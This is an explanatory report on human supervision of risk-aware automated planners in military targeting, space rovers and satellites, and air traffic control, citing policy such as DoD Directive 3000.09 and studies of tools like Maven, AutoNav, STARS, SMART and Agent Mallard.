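Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They found that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS. This trust developed through hands-on experience and stories of pilots the system had saved, while unneeded recoveries threatened it. The pilots were judging the system's actual record, which is a better basis for trust than a confidence label.

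That record depends on the hazard being terrain, which doesn't move or adapt to the system, so a good map stays accurate for years. It is therefore evidence for brief automatic control where the danger is well mapped and the correct action is almost never in doubt. It is much weaker evidence for automatic decisions about an enemy, and no evidence for automatic decisions about whom to attack.

### US rules on human judgement

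The main US policy on such decisions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require a person to approve every shot. US policy does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

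The directive has three main categories, which differ in what a lost radio link does to the supervisor's role.

| Category | Who selects the target | Effect of a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person selects a target or a specific group of targets | The weapon may continue to the chosen target, but nobody can call it back |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon, while a person watches and can stop it | The person can no longer stop it |
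| Autonomous | The weapon, without further human action | Little changes, because the weapon needed no contact |

A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop". This description is stricter than the directive's text, which allows for weapons in all three categories.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a recent law requires the Defense Department to notify Congress of any waiver.

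Several requirements apply directly to planners. Testing must include "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so success against a fixed set of simulated ships would not be enough. The interface must clearly separate the operator's actions from the system's and give feedback on the system's status. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input, and if the enemy is jamming the link, it can only stop.

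The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or software that isn't part of a weapon system. The silent failure in the Georgia Tech study would therefore have violated the directive's rule on status feedback only if the aircraft had been armed.

These rules are changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year, so some details of the 2023 text may no longer apply. A Senate committee has also drafted a law that would require ways to intervene, fail-safes for manual control and records of how a weapon selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The law would set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could help researchers check predicted risks against real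 events. Yet the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee testing.

Militaries are adopting autonomous weapons faster than rules are being made for them. In February 2025, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb that June, operators selected targets on Russian airfields, but the drones could adjust their flight and continue after losing the radio signal. These cases show that the technology can work in wartime, but they were not controlled trials and don't provide a comparison of error rates with and without human supervision.

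The United States is preparing to use such systems on a larger scale. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. It is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Maven and the Minab school strike

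The Maven Smart System, a decision-support tool that runs on software from Palantir, helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. Its use shows how hard it is to check a machine's recommendations at wartime speed, but does not test a planner that keeps the probability of failure within a limit.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. If a thorough check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would require 83 people working around the clock. The rate alone does not show that the checks were poor, because staff could have reviewed many fixed targets before the war. However, critics at a Washington hearing warned that targeting may now outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026,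 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the site had changed, but the military's record of it had not been adequately updated.

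The summary of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) makes a weaker claim than the headline. It lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

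The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but this has not been confirmed. It is also unclear what that person saw, how long they had to check it, and whether the strike would have happened without AI. People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

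If the outdated record was the main cause, a risk-aware planner might have made the same mistake. Using a record that listed the school as a military site, it would have calculated and displayed a low risk to civilians. Showing the age of the record might have prompted somebody to check a newer image. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian deaths and that AI can speed up such errors. He says militaries don't get tools to prevent these errors because they rarely ask for any.

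## Space missions: supervision across delay and scarce contact

JPL reports that NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres across Mars in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025. A signal takes about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and a Mars rover, according to Anthropic. If a driver on Earth had seen a sand trap in an image from the rover and sent a stop command at once, the command would have arrived about 40 minutes after the rover sent the image. At its average speed that day, the rover would have driven about another 66 metres by then.

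Controllers therefore have to delegate in advance. They might send an order such as "Reach the outcrop by Thursday evening, keep at least 2,000 watt-hours in the battery and keep the risk of losing the rover below 1%. If no plan fits, park in the sun and report." The risk bound has to cover everything that could happen before the next contact, because nobody can tighten it until then.

A rover can still send its operators a question if it can wait for the answer, as it usually can when parked in sunlight. A probe about to fly past a comet doesn't have time to wait, and a solar-powered rover in the dark drains its battery while waiting.

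Infrequent contact, like signal delay, slows supervision. If controllers can reach a spacecraft only once a day and a fault occurs an hour after contact, they cannot respond for 23 hours, even if the signal takes a second.

| Setting | One-way signal time | What limits the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 12.5 minutes at the average distance | Answers come too late to steer by |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | Terrain can block the signal, and a team may need hours to solve a fault |
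| Orbit 500 km above Earth | Under 10 milliseconds | One ground station has contact for at most about 12 minutes per pass, unless relay satellites help |
| Astronaut beside a robot | None | The robot can hit the astronaut before anyone reacts |

### What has flown

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance set the record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). Its odometer reached 45.22 kilometres, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). It drove over 90% of that distance with AutoNav, onboard software that examines the ground ahead and steers around obstacles. The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity used the first version of AutoNav for only about 5% of their driving.

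People still decide where the rover goes by setting waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and AutoNav finds a way between them. It relies only on the rover's own view, so it cannot plan far ahead. The 90% figure also depends on how often controllers choose to use the software. Stimpson and colleagues found with Curiosity that this choice can change when operators think the danger has changed.

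For the December 2025 drives, AI software took on another part of the work, drafting the routes, but it ran on Earth. JPL's engineers gave Claude material from years of rover driving. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

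The engineers then checked the commands in a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. JPL says this verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables and ensured the commands would work with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. The engineers also reviewed the waypoints and made minor changes, including the one near the sand ripples. On Mars, AutoNav could still steer around obstacles.

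After a drive, the rover's planners can use a visualisation tool called Caspian to see why the rover chose one path over others, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains. An annotated NASA image shows both the planned and actual routes of the second drive. Such records help people learn from drives they could not watch live.

None of these checks produced a probability of failure. A simulation can verify half a million variables and still miss soft sand that is not on its map. In 2009, Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. The engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, but this has not been measured.

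Other spacecraft have acted alone for longer or in more dangerous situations. The table draws mainly on *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025).

| Mission | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space One, launched in 1998 | Its Remote Agent software controlled the spacecraft | It ran for a combined 24 hours without human supervision |
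| DART, 2005 | Tried to approach another satellite without help | After a series of faults, it hit the satellite |
| Orbital Express, 2007 | Approached, captured, refuelled and inspected a test satellite | It succeeded |
| Three Mars rovers, from 2009 | AEGIS software chose targets to study, using scientists' criteria | Curiosity and Perseverance adopted it after Opportunity |

These missions show that spacecraft can carry out complicated tasks alone, and DART shows how such a task can go wrong when nobody is able to stop it. None tested a planner that keeps the probability of failure within a limit set by controllers. The risk-aware planners for rovers described next have run only in simulation, except for one that researchers also tried at sea.

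### Leaving the dark in time

Some craters near the Moon's south pole have ground that sunlight never reaches and that may contain water ice. A solar-powered rover can explore there only as long as its battery lasts. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) presents a planner for such trips. The planner tries to route the rover to as many scientific sites as possible, in a fixed order, while keeping the probability of mission failure within a set limit (a chance constraint). The mission fails if the rover does not reach a safe haven, usually a fairly sunny place, in time and with enough charge.

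The main danger is a random fault that stops the rover. Lamarre and colleagues assume one fault per 5 kilometres on average and a recovery time of 10 hours, during which the rover's software or a team on Earth solves the problem. Over d kilometres, the chance of no fault is

Pr(no fault) = e^(−d/5)

In the main test, the rover had 82 hours to visit five sites in Cabeus Crater. It had only a 20% chance of driving the planned 7.9-kilometre route without a fault. Driving and scientific work alone took 55 hours, so the rover could complete the tour after two faults but not after three. The chance of three or more was about 21%. The rover therefore needed a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation it may reach, including when to give up on the remaining sites.

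The planner builds and uses this policy in four steps.

1. For each combination of place, time and battery charge, it works out the safest way to a haven and the chance that even this will fail. This is the recovery policy.
2. It searches backwards from the last site for the quickest route, calculates the risk at every point and drops any point where the risk exceeds Δ.
3. If no route to all the sites fits the bound, it drops the last site and tries again.
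4. After a fault, it searches for a new route from the rover's position. If it finds none, the rover follows the recovery policy.

For each move from one map square to the next, the risk is

R = p₀ × R(next) + p₁ × V(here) + p₂ × V(next)

Here p₀ is the chance of no fault, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a fault in the first and second half of the move. R(next) is the risk of continuing from the next square, and V is the risk of following the recovery policy after a 10-hour stop. For a 240-metre move, p₀ is 95.3%, p₁ is 2.4% and p₂ is 2.3%. Suppose the risk is 1% for continuing, 10% for recovery from the present square and 20% for recovery from the next. The total risk is about 1.7%, which is within a 2% bound.

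Lamarre and colleagues compared the planned route with one from a planner that ignored faults.

| | Ignores faults | Limits risk to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Route length | 7.5 km | 7.9 km |
| Duration without faults | 53.4 hours | 55.9 hours |
| Highest risk along the route | 23% | 1.7% |

The safer route added half a kilometre and two and a half hours to the drive. It kept the rover in sunlight slightly longer, and closer to safety when a fault would be most dangerous.

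In 10,000 simulated trips with random faults, the new planner failed 1.5% of the time. Its average score was 2.77, with one point earned for each site and a thousandth of a point deducted for every other action, so the rover usually gave up some of the five sites. An established method that optimises the whole policy failed 0.8% of the time and scored 2.79. The new planner was faster, taking half an hour to produce its first plan while the other method took two hours. Controllers who could wait two hours would have done slightly better with the older method, though its computing needs grow quickly on larger maps.

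The planner applies the full 2% bound again after each fault, so the total risk could exceed 2% on some missions, although it did not in this test.

The simulated faults followed the same model that the planner used, so the 1.5% result tests the planner's calculations but not the model's accuracy. If faults came every 2.5 kilometres instead of every 5, the chance of three or more on this route would rise from 21% to 61%. A plan based on quick answers from Earth will also underestimate the risk when the team there is slow. If the team needed 20 hours to solve each fault, the rover could have at most one and still complete the tour, and the chance of two or more is 47% at the original fault rate.

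Lamarre and colleagues also simulated longer trips with a 5% bound, in which the rover had to save enough energy to survive the lunar night. They show two trips with six faults each, and the rover reached safety in only one. These examples show how the policy behaves but do not provide a failure rate. Lamarre and colleagues say future versions should allow for faults of different severity, since a real rover would not need exactly 10 hours to recover from every one.

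### Deciding when to call home

A rover also has motors, cameras and drills that can break. Most spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering a safe mode and waiting for instructions, which protects the spacecraft but stops its work. Researchers at Caltech, JPL and MIT designed the Resilient Spacecraft Executive to keep working through most faults. McGhan, Murray and colleagues, in *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations*, describe its three layers:

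- a deliberative layer, which turns the controllers' goals and acceptable risk into a plan
- a habitual layer, which carries out each part of the plan with methods prepared in advance
- a reflexive layer, which controls the hardware

A state estimator gives all three information about the spacecraft and its surroundings. In the paper's example, controllers set an acceptable level of risk and ask a rover to look for rock samples in an area. The deliberative layer chooses waypoints and limits the power the rover may use to reach each one. Three problems then occur.

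| Problem | Response | Controllers' role |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle is missing from the orbital map | The habitual layer steers around it within the power limit and logs it | None |
| A motor weakens and uses more power | The deliberative layer chooses a more cautious path and relaxes the power limit | None |
| The motor fails completely | The rover stops, because driving on would exceed the risk bound, and reports to Earth | Decide what to do next |

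The deliberative layer may change the power limits, which it set itself, but not the risk bound, which the controllers set. If it can no longer meet that bound, it contacts them. This rule makes clear which decisions return to people. It also makes accurate diagnosis critical, because a rover that mistakes a failing motor for a weak one could keep driving when it should stop.

McGhan and colleagues tested the example in two rover simulators using a simplified version of p-Sulu that split the risk equally among obstacles. They report that the software responded promptly and effectively, but give no failure rates. The *2017 Technical Development Progress Update* (2017) from the Keck Institute for Space Studies, which supported the project, describes later simulations. When a rover's main camera failed, the software assigned the remaining pictures to the rover's hazard camera. When one site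 had no interesting rock, the software moved the sampling to a later site.

The team also used the planner with underwater gliders, where contact is scarce because the gliders exchange data only when they surface. Operators used the planner to choose observations and paths between surfacings, and it produced commands that the gliders could carry out directly. In the Santa Barbara Basin in September 2016, a glider reached 13 of 18 scientific targets within the planned time windows, coming within 15 metres of each, in currents of up to 80% of its own speed.

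That is a good result in difficult water, but KISS does not compare it with how the operators would have done without the planner. It also reports no predicted risks to compare with the five missed targets. The sea trials therefore show that people could use the planner on a real vehicle, but not that its risk estimates were calibrated or that it improved joint performance.

### Satellites that work close together

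Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy* (2026) that satellite operations still rely heavily on monitoring and commands from the ground. This becomes a problem when one satellite inspects or services another, because the two can collide between contacts with the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme developed software for such work. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its three main parts fit together.

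A neural network proposes how the satellite should move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. A separate safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary. For most rules, the filter uses control barrier functions, as the automated pilot in the Georgia Tech study did.

The filter can enforce 14 rules at once, such as keeping a safe distance, slowing down near the other satellite and keeping sensitive sensors away from the Sun. One rule, especially useful when nobody is in contact, is that the satellite's natural motion must not cause a collision for an extended period if the thrusters fail. Some elliptical paths around the other satellite meet this rule and need no fuel, so the satellite can stay on one while it waits for instructions.

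These rules limit the satellite's behaviour without estimating a probability, so STARS is not risk-aware in the same sense as the lunar planner. Its supervisor sets limits such as a minimum battery charge instead of Δ.

The third part is the operator interface, where the operator compares several proposed paths, each from a network trained with different priorities, such as saving time or fuel. The operator can also change the safety limits, rank the rules, switch them off or override the network with scripted commands. A timeline is meant to show when and why the filter intervened. The team had hoped to let operators adjust the network's priorities during a mission, but the method was not mature enough, so operators choose among pretrained networks.

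Networks that trained with the safety filter, but without a penalty when it stepped in, came to depend on it in risky situations. A penalty encourages a network to learn safe behaviour itself. In a simple two-dimensional docking task, researchers proved that a network would always dock and never crash from any point in a set starting area. Such proofs are not yet practical for the more complicated tasks that STARS is meant for, which is why the separate filter matters.

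The team tested the software in simulation and on drones that imitated the motion of satellites, but the software has not controlled a satellite in orbit. On spacecraft-type processors, the networks and most versions of the filter needed less than 2 milliseconds per calculation, which is fast enough for the inspection task. The test did not include the slower processors with the strongest protection against radiation.

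There is even less evidence about people. Members of the US Space Force helped develop the interface, but Hobbs and colleagues left studies of its effectiveness to future work. In a laboratory test at Georgia Tech, people used a joystick to turn a model spacecraft while the filter kept the spacecraft's sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. The test showed that the filter can correct human commands, not only a network's, but it did not measure workload, situation awareness or whether people relied on the filter appropriately. A study with experienced spacecraft operators should also check whether they notice when somebody has switched off a safety rule or set a limit wrongly.

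### An astronaut beside a robot

When an astronaut and a robot share a workspace, the robot has to predict what the person will do in the next second or two. Researchers at MIT proposed using uncertainty about the person's next action as part of the robot's risk estimate, as Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, explain. They measured this with the entropy rate. In a situation where a person might take actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

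H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy rate averages this over the situations that arise during the task. If an astronaut is equally likely to reach for either of two tools, H is 1 bit. If one tool has a 90% chance, H falls to about 0.47 bits, and the robot can predict the movement more confidently. Entropy doesn't measure danger, though. For the same probabilities, it is the same whether both tools are far from the robot or one is in its path, so the robot also has to consider where each action would lead.

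*Developing an Adaptive Robotic Assistant for Close Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration in Space* (Lasota, Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) describes a pilot experiment on risk-aware robot motion. On average, people and robots moved at the same time 24% more, finished the task 13% faster and stayed 19.9% farther apart. The robot seemed to improve both safety and speed, perhaps because people could keep working instead of waiting for its arm to move away.

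The paper's abstract gives no sample size or margin of error for these averages, so they justify a larger study but don't reliably estimate the benefit. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) reports a later experiment that compared an adaptive robot with one that always took the shortest path.

| | 2013 pilot | 2015 experiment |
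|---|---|---|
| Time moving at the same time | 24% more | 19.9% more |
| Task completion | 13% faster | 5.57% faster |
| Distance between person and robot | 19.9% greater | 15.1% greater |

All three benefits appeared again, but the gain in speed was less than half as large. People also said they felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot. Neither experiment took place in space, where a floating astronaut may move differently and the robot may be less certain of its own position.

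The average distance is also a weak measure of safety, because a robot could stay farther away for most of the task and still come within a few centimetres once. A better test would record the smallest distance, the robot's speed at that moment, and how often it had to stop to avoid a collision.

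## Air traffic control: advice and automation under very low tolerance for error

Air traffic control involves two jobs on very different timescales. Traffic managers plan the flow hours ahead, so that no airport or block of airspace receives more flights than it can handle. Controllers keep individual aircraft apart within minutes. At cruising height, they usually need at least 5 nautical miles between two aircraft horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. (All miles below are nautical.)

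A poor flow plan mostly wastes time and fuel, because controllers can still turn or hold the aircraft later, but a wrong instruction to one of two converging aircraft may leave no time to correct it. Traffic volume also matters. With 40,000 flights a day, a serious error on one flight in 100,000 would happen about every two and a half days. The 0.001% limit that looked strict for a single storm flight would therefore be far too loose here.

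### From a probability to an instruction

An airliner at 480 knots covers 8 miles a minute. The table gives the effect of typical errors on where it will be.

| Source of uncertainty | Five minutes ahead | Two hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wind differs from the forecast by 10 knots | 0.8 miles | 20 miles |
| Pilot starts a manoeuvre 30 seconds late | 4 miles | Little effect, since later instructions can correct it |
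| Aircraft departs 10 minutes late | None, since it is already flying | 80 miles |
| Storm grows or moves | Pilots may ask to turn away from it | It may close a route that the plan relies on |

A flow planner must account mainly for departures and storms, while a tool for keeping aircraft apart must allow for pilots who are slow to respond.

Suppose two airliners at the same height are on crossing paths, and software predicts that they will pass 7 miles apart. Fifteen minutes before they pass, the prediction has a standard deviation of 4 miles, so the chance that they will come within 5 miles of each other is 31%. If the controller acted on every such prediction, about seven instructions in ten would be unnecessary. Ten minutes later, the standard deviation has fallen to 1 mile, and if the software still predicts 7 miles, the chance is only 2%. But if the aircraft do need to change course,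 waiting makes the correction larger. Shifting a path sideways by 5 miles takes a turn of about 2° fifteen minutes before they pass and 7° five minutes before.

The controller has to turn a probability of conflict into a definite instruction, such as "descend to flight level 320" (32,000 feet). For two aircraft meeting head-on, this has to happen early. If the controller needs 40 seconds to read the warning and decide and 10 seconds to speak, and the pilot needs 30 seconds to respond and 40 to descend 1,000 feet, the whole process takes two minutes. The aircraft close at 16 miles a minute, so they must be at least 37 miles apart when the warning appears (32 miles of closing, plus the 5 miles of separation they have to keep). A later warning would not leave enough time for this descent, even if its probability were well calibrated.

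### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. Air Space Intelligence developed the tool under a broader 12-year contract worth $875 million.

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic and find problems before flights depart. It then helps the FAA and airlines agree on routes and departure times, and updates its forecasts during the day. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

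The FAA's tool draws on about 200 data streams, including controller staffing, and lets staff consider changes hours or days in advance, according to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). Before the launch, Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that officials hoped to predict airspace conditions up to six months in advance. At that range, a planner can use published schedules and typical seasonal weather, but not the position of a particular storm.

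*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how a recommendation passes through several people. FAA specialists in Washington study the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to use them. This process can work when there are hours to spare, but it would be too slow for two aircraft 37 miles apart. Each office may also assume that another has examined the recommendation properly, and adding more checks would not necessarily solve that problem.

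The FAA's fact sheet mentions no probability of failure and no limit on risk, so it gives no grounds for calling SMART risk-aware. To see what a risk-aware planner would add, suppose an airspace sector can take 40 flights an hour and a planner expects 36, with a standard deviation of 5. Traffic looks safe on a display that shows only "36 of 40", but there is an 18% chance of more than 40 flights. A risk-aware planner would report the 18% and let managers set a limit. With a limit of 5%, it would recommend moving four flights elsewhere.

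### What critics asked and what the FAA reported

Critics objected to the way the FAA introduced the tool at least as much as to the tool itself. On launch day, Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the three airports, called for its suspension. He said in his office's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026) that he had learned controllers had no part in designing SMART and no training on it before the launch. He wanted feedback from controllers and independent stress tests first. A conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford later eased some of his worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

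More than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause on 9 October, in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They said they had seen no safety evaluation, and that some frontline staff had heard of the launch only days before it or not at all. They also raised automation bias, which they thought more likely among overworked staff. Several of their questions would be good ones for any supervised planner:

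- How does it perform in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage?
- How much weight should staff give its recommendations?
- Can controllers override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it?
- Does anyone record which recommendations staff accept and reject?
- What result would count as success in the 90-day evaluation?

Bedford defended the tool to Reuters, saying "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. That is plausible, but the pilots who followed a computer's route between two Texas thunderstorms also had a better tool than the pilots without one, and it did not lead them to a better decision.

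On 10 November, day 50 of the planned 90, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle traffic between airports. By the agency's count, 180 flights had taken new routes with the tool's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. In its announcement, the FAA did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, according to Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026). House Democrats asked again later that month, as Ryan reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026).

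The savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons, from fewer than four flights a day. They are encouraging but hard to interpret. The real benefit could be larger if moving one flight out of a crowded sector saves time for the flights behind it, or smaller if it crowds another sector. The figures also leave out how many recommendations staff rejected and whether traffic managers would have found the same reroutes themselves. To measure joint performance, the FAA could compare delays across all flights and controllers' workload on similar days with and without SMART.

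### Agent Mallard: planning for the next few minutes

Agent Mallard is an experimental planner for the second job, keeping aircraft apart. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which comes from the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The planner is meant to perform well and be easy to explain, a rare combination. Software that learns by trial and error can perform well but is difficult to explain. Experts' rules make software easy to explain, but software that follows them seldom checks whether a standard manoeuvre will be safe in the present traffic.

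**Structured routes.** Mallard works only where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, or "motorways in the sky". Each route has a centreline with an extra lane 3.5 miles to either side. If two aircraft meet head-on, each can move to the lane on its own left, which puts them 7 miles apart. Both have to move, because an aircraft that stayed on the centreline would be only 3.5 miles from the other. If each then keeps within 1 mile of its lane, the gap is never less than

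7 − 1 − 1 = 5 miles

Kent and colleagues call this a guarantee, but the navigation standard behind it, RNAV 1, requires aircraft to stay within 1 mile of their intended route for only 95% of flying time. If two aircraft barely met the standard and their errors were independent and normally distributed, they would pass less than 5 miles apart about 0.3% of the time. Satellite navigation is usually much more accurate than that, so the real probability should be far lower, but someone still has to estimate it.

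A controller who can steer aircraft freely has 72 headings to choose from, in steps of 5°, and about 20 heights between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes about two million combinations for two aircraft. Replacing the 72 headings with three lanes cuts this to 3,600. Mallard narrows the choice further by sorting conflicts into 36 classes, according to whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their paths, and which one is faster. Each class has a ranked list of solutions that experts helped write, such as changing lanes, descending, climbing, or having one aircraft follow the other at the same speed.

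**Testing before acting.** Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds.

1. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic. This includes aircraft due to arrive within 15 minutes.
2. It runs all the plans together through a digital twin of the airspace for up to an hour ahead. It varies the wind and the pilots' response times. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed and every aircraft flew on for 15 minutes without new instructions.
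3. If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, it takes the earliest conflict and finds the instruction that caused it.
4. It replaces that part of both plans with the first solution on the list and simulates the whole airspace again.
5. If the change has created a new conflict, it tries to solve that one too. After three changes without success, it goes back and tries the next solution on an earlier list.
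6. It accepts the first complete plan that passes every test, even if a slightly shorter one exists.

Mallard also cannot reverse a change while the danger lasts. Once it has moved an aircraft right to avoid another, it cannot move that aircraft left until the two have passed. This stops the search from looping and spares pilots a string of contradictory instructions.

The finished plan ties most instructions to events instead of clock times, such as "return to the centreline once the other aircraft has passed". If the wind slows one aircraft by a minute, the instruction comes a minute later.

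When the search finds no workable plan, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts the controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests. The limit of three changes could cause this more often than it should, because the published procedure counts unrelated conflicts towards the same limit. Four easy conflicts in different parts of the sector would exceed it. The researchers say the limit can be raised, though each extra change multiplies the number of plans to simulate.

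Mallard is closer to a risk-aware planner than SMART appears to be, because it tests each plan against uncertainty. But it accepts or rejects plans without letting the controller set a risk bound, and a plan that passes every simulation may still carry a meaningful risk. If a plan passes 100 simulations with random variations in wind and pilot response, its chance of failure could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Repeating the tests every few seconds helps, because later tests start from newer positions, but it cannot correct an error in the digital twin.

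### What a controller would see

Mallard picks each solution from a known list, so it can display a reason that a controller would recognise. In one example, the display marks two aircraft 13 minutes before one would descend through the other's height. The controller can drag a slider through time, watch the two tracks approach each other and confirm the problem without relying on the suggested solution.

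Kent and colleagues propose two displays. The detailed one lets trainees and instructors replay every conflict, the solutions that Mallard considered and the changes it made. The simpler one, for live traffic, shows the intended paths, the points where instructions will be due, and clearances (formal permissions to fly a certain path or at a certain height) ready for the controller to review. It shows the reasons only if the controller asks for them. This reduces clutter, but as with other displays that give detail on demand, controllers may not ask for the reasons behind a wrong suggestion if it looks ordinary.

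The evidence so far is thin. UK controllers and instructors who walked through examples found that Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own. Mallard has also solved a small subset of the simulated exercises that its designers adapted from controller training, mostly ones with isolated conflicts. It still has to complete the full set, which includes several conflicts at once and realistic traffic. The researchers also plan to compare it with human controllers on the same traffic and look for situations where it fails. They have built prototypes of both displays but have not tested them with controllers, so nobody knows yet whether people would catch its mistakes.

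Another problem is that Mallard assumes no severe weather and no failure of the route structure. If storms close the lanes, people take over and steer aircraft freely, a skill the lanes make less necessary on ordinary days.

### Giving the machine its own flights

On Mallard's live display, the controller would review the machine's suggestions for every aircraft. Researchers at TU Delft have studied another arrangement, in which the controller handles some flights and automation handles the rest. Each flight then has one clear owner, but conflicts are harder to divide because the two aircraft involved may have different owners.

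Suppose a sector contains 20 aircraft, which form 190 possible pairs.

| Flights given to automation | Pairs with both flights under the controller | Mixed pairs | Pairs with both flights under automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| 15 | 10 | 75 | 105 |

If a controller hands 10 of 20 flights to automation, 145 of the 190 possible pairs of aircraft (76%) still include at least one that the controller handles. With five flights left, 45% of pairs do. If every pair were equally likely to come into conflict and flights were handed over at random, the controller's work would fall by a much smaller percentage than the number of flights.

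A better method is to choose flights that will stay away from the others, such as those cruising straight through at an altitude no other flight is using, so that mixed pairs rarely matter. But the choice depends on a forecast, and a storm that pushes all the flights into the same gap will mix the two groups just when the controller is busiest.

The arrangement also needs a rule for which aircraft moves when a flight handled by the controller conflicts with one handled by the software. Without such a rule, the controller might turn one aircraft right while the software turns the other towards it. The simplest rule is that the software always moves its own aircraft and treats the controller's instructions as fixed. The controller can then ignore most of the software's flights, provided that the software reports early when it cannot find a safe path around one of the controller's aircraft.

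### Uncrewed traffic

TU Delft has also studied how people interact with uncrewed traffic management, the services that coordinate drones at low altitude. There may be far too many drones for a controller to handle individually, so a more realistic task is to open and close areas while software reroutes the drones.

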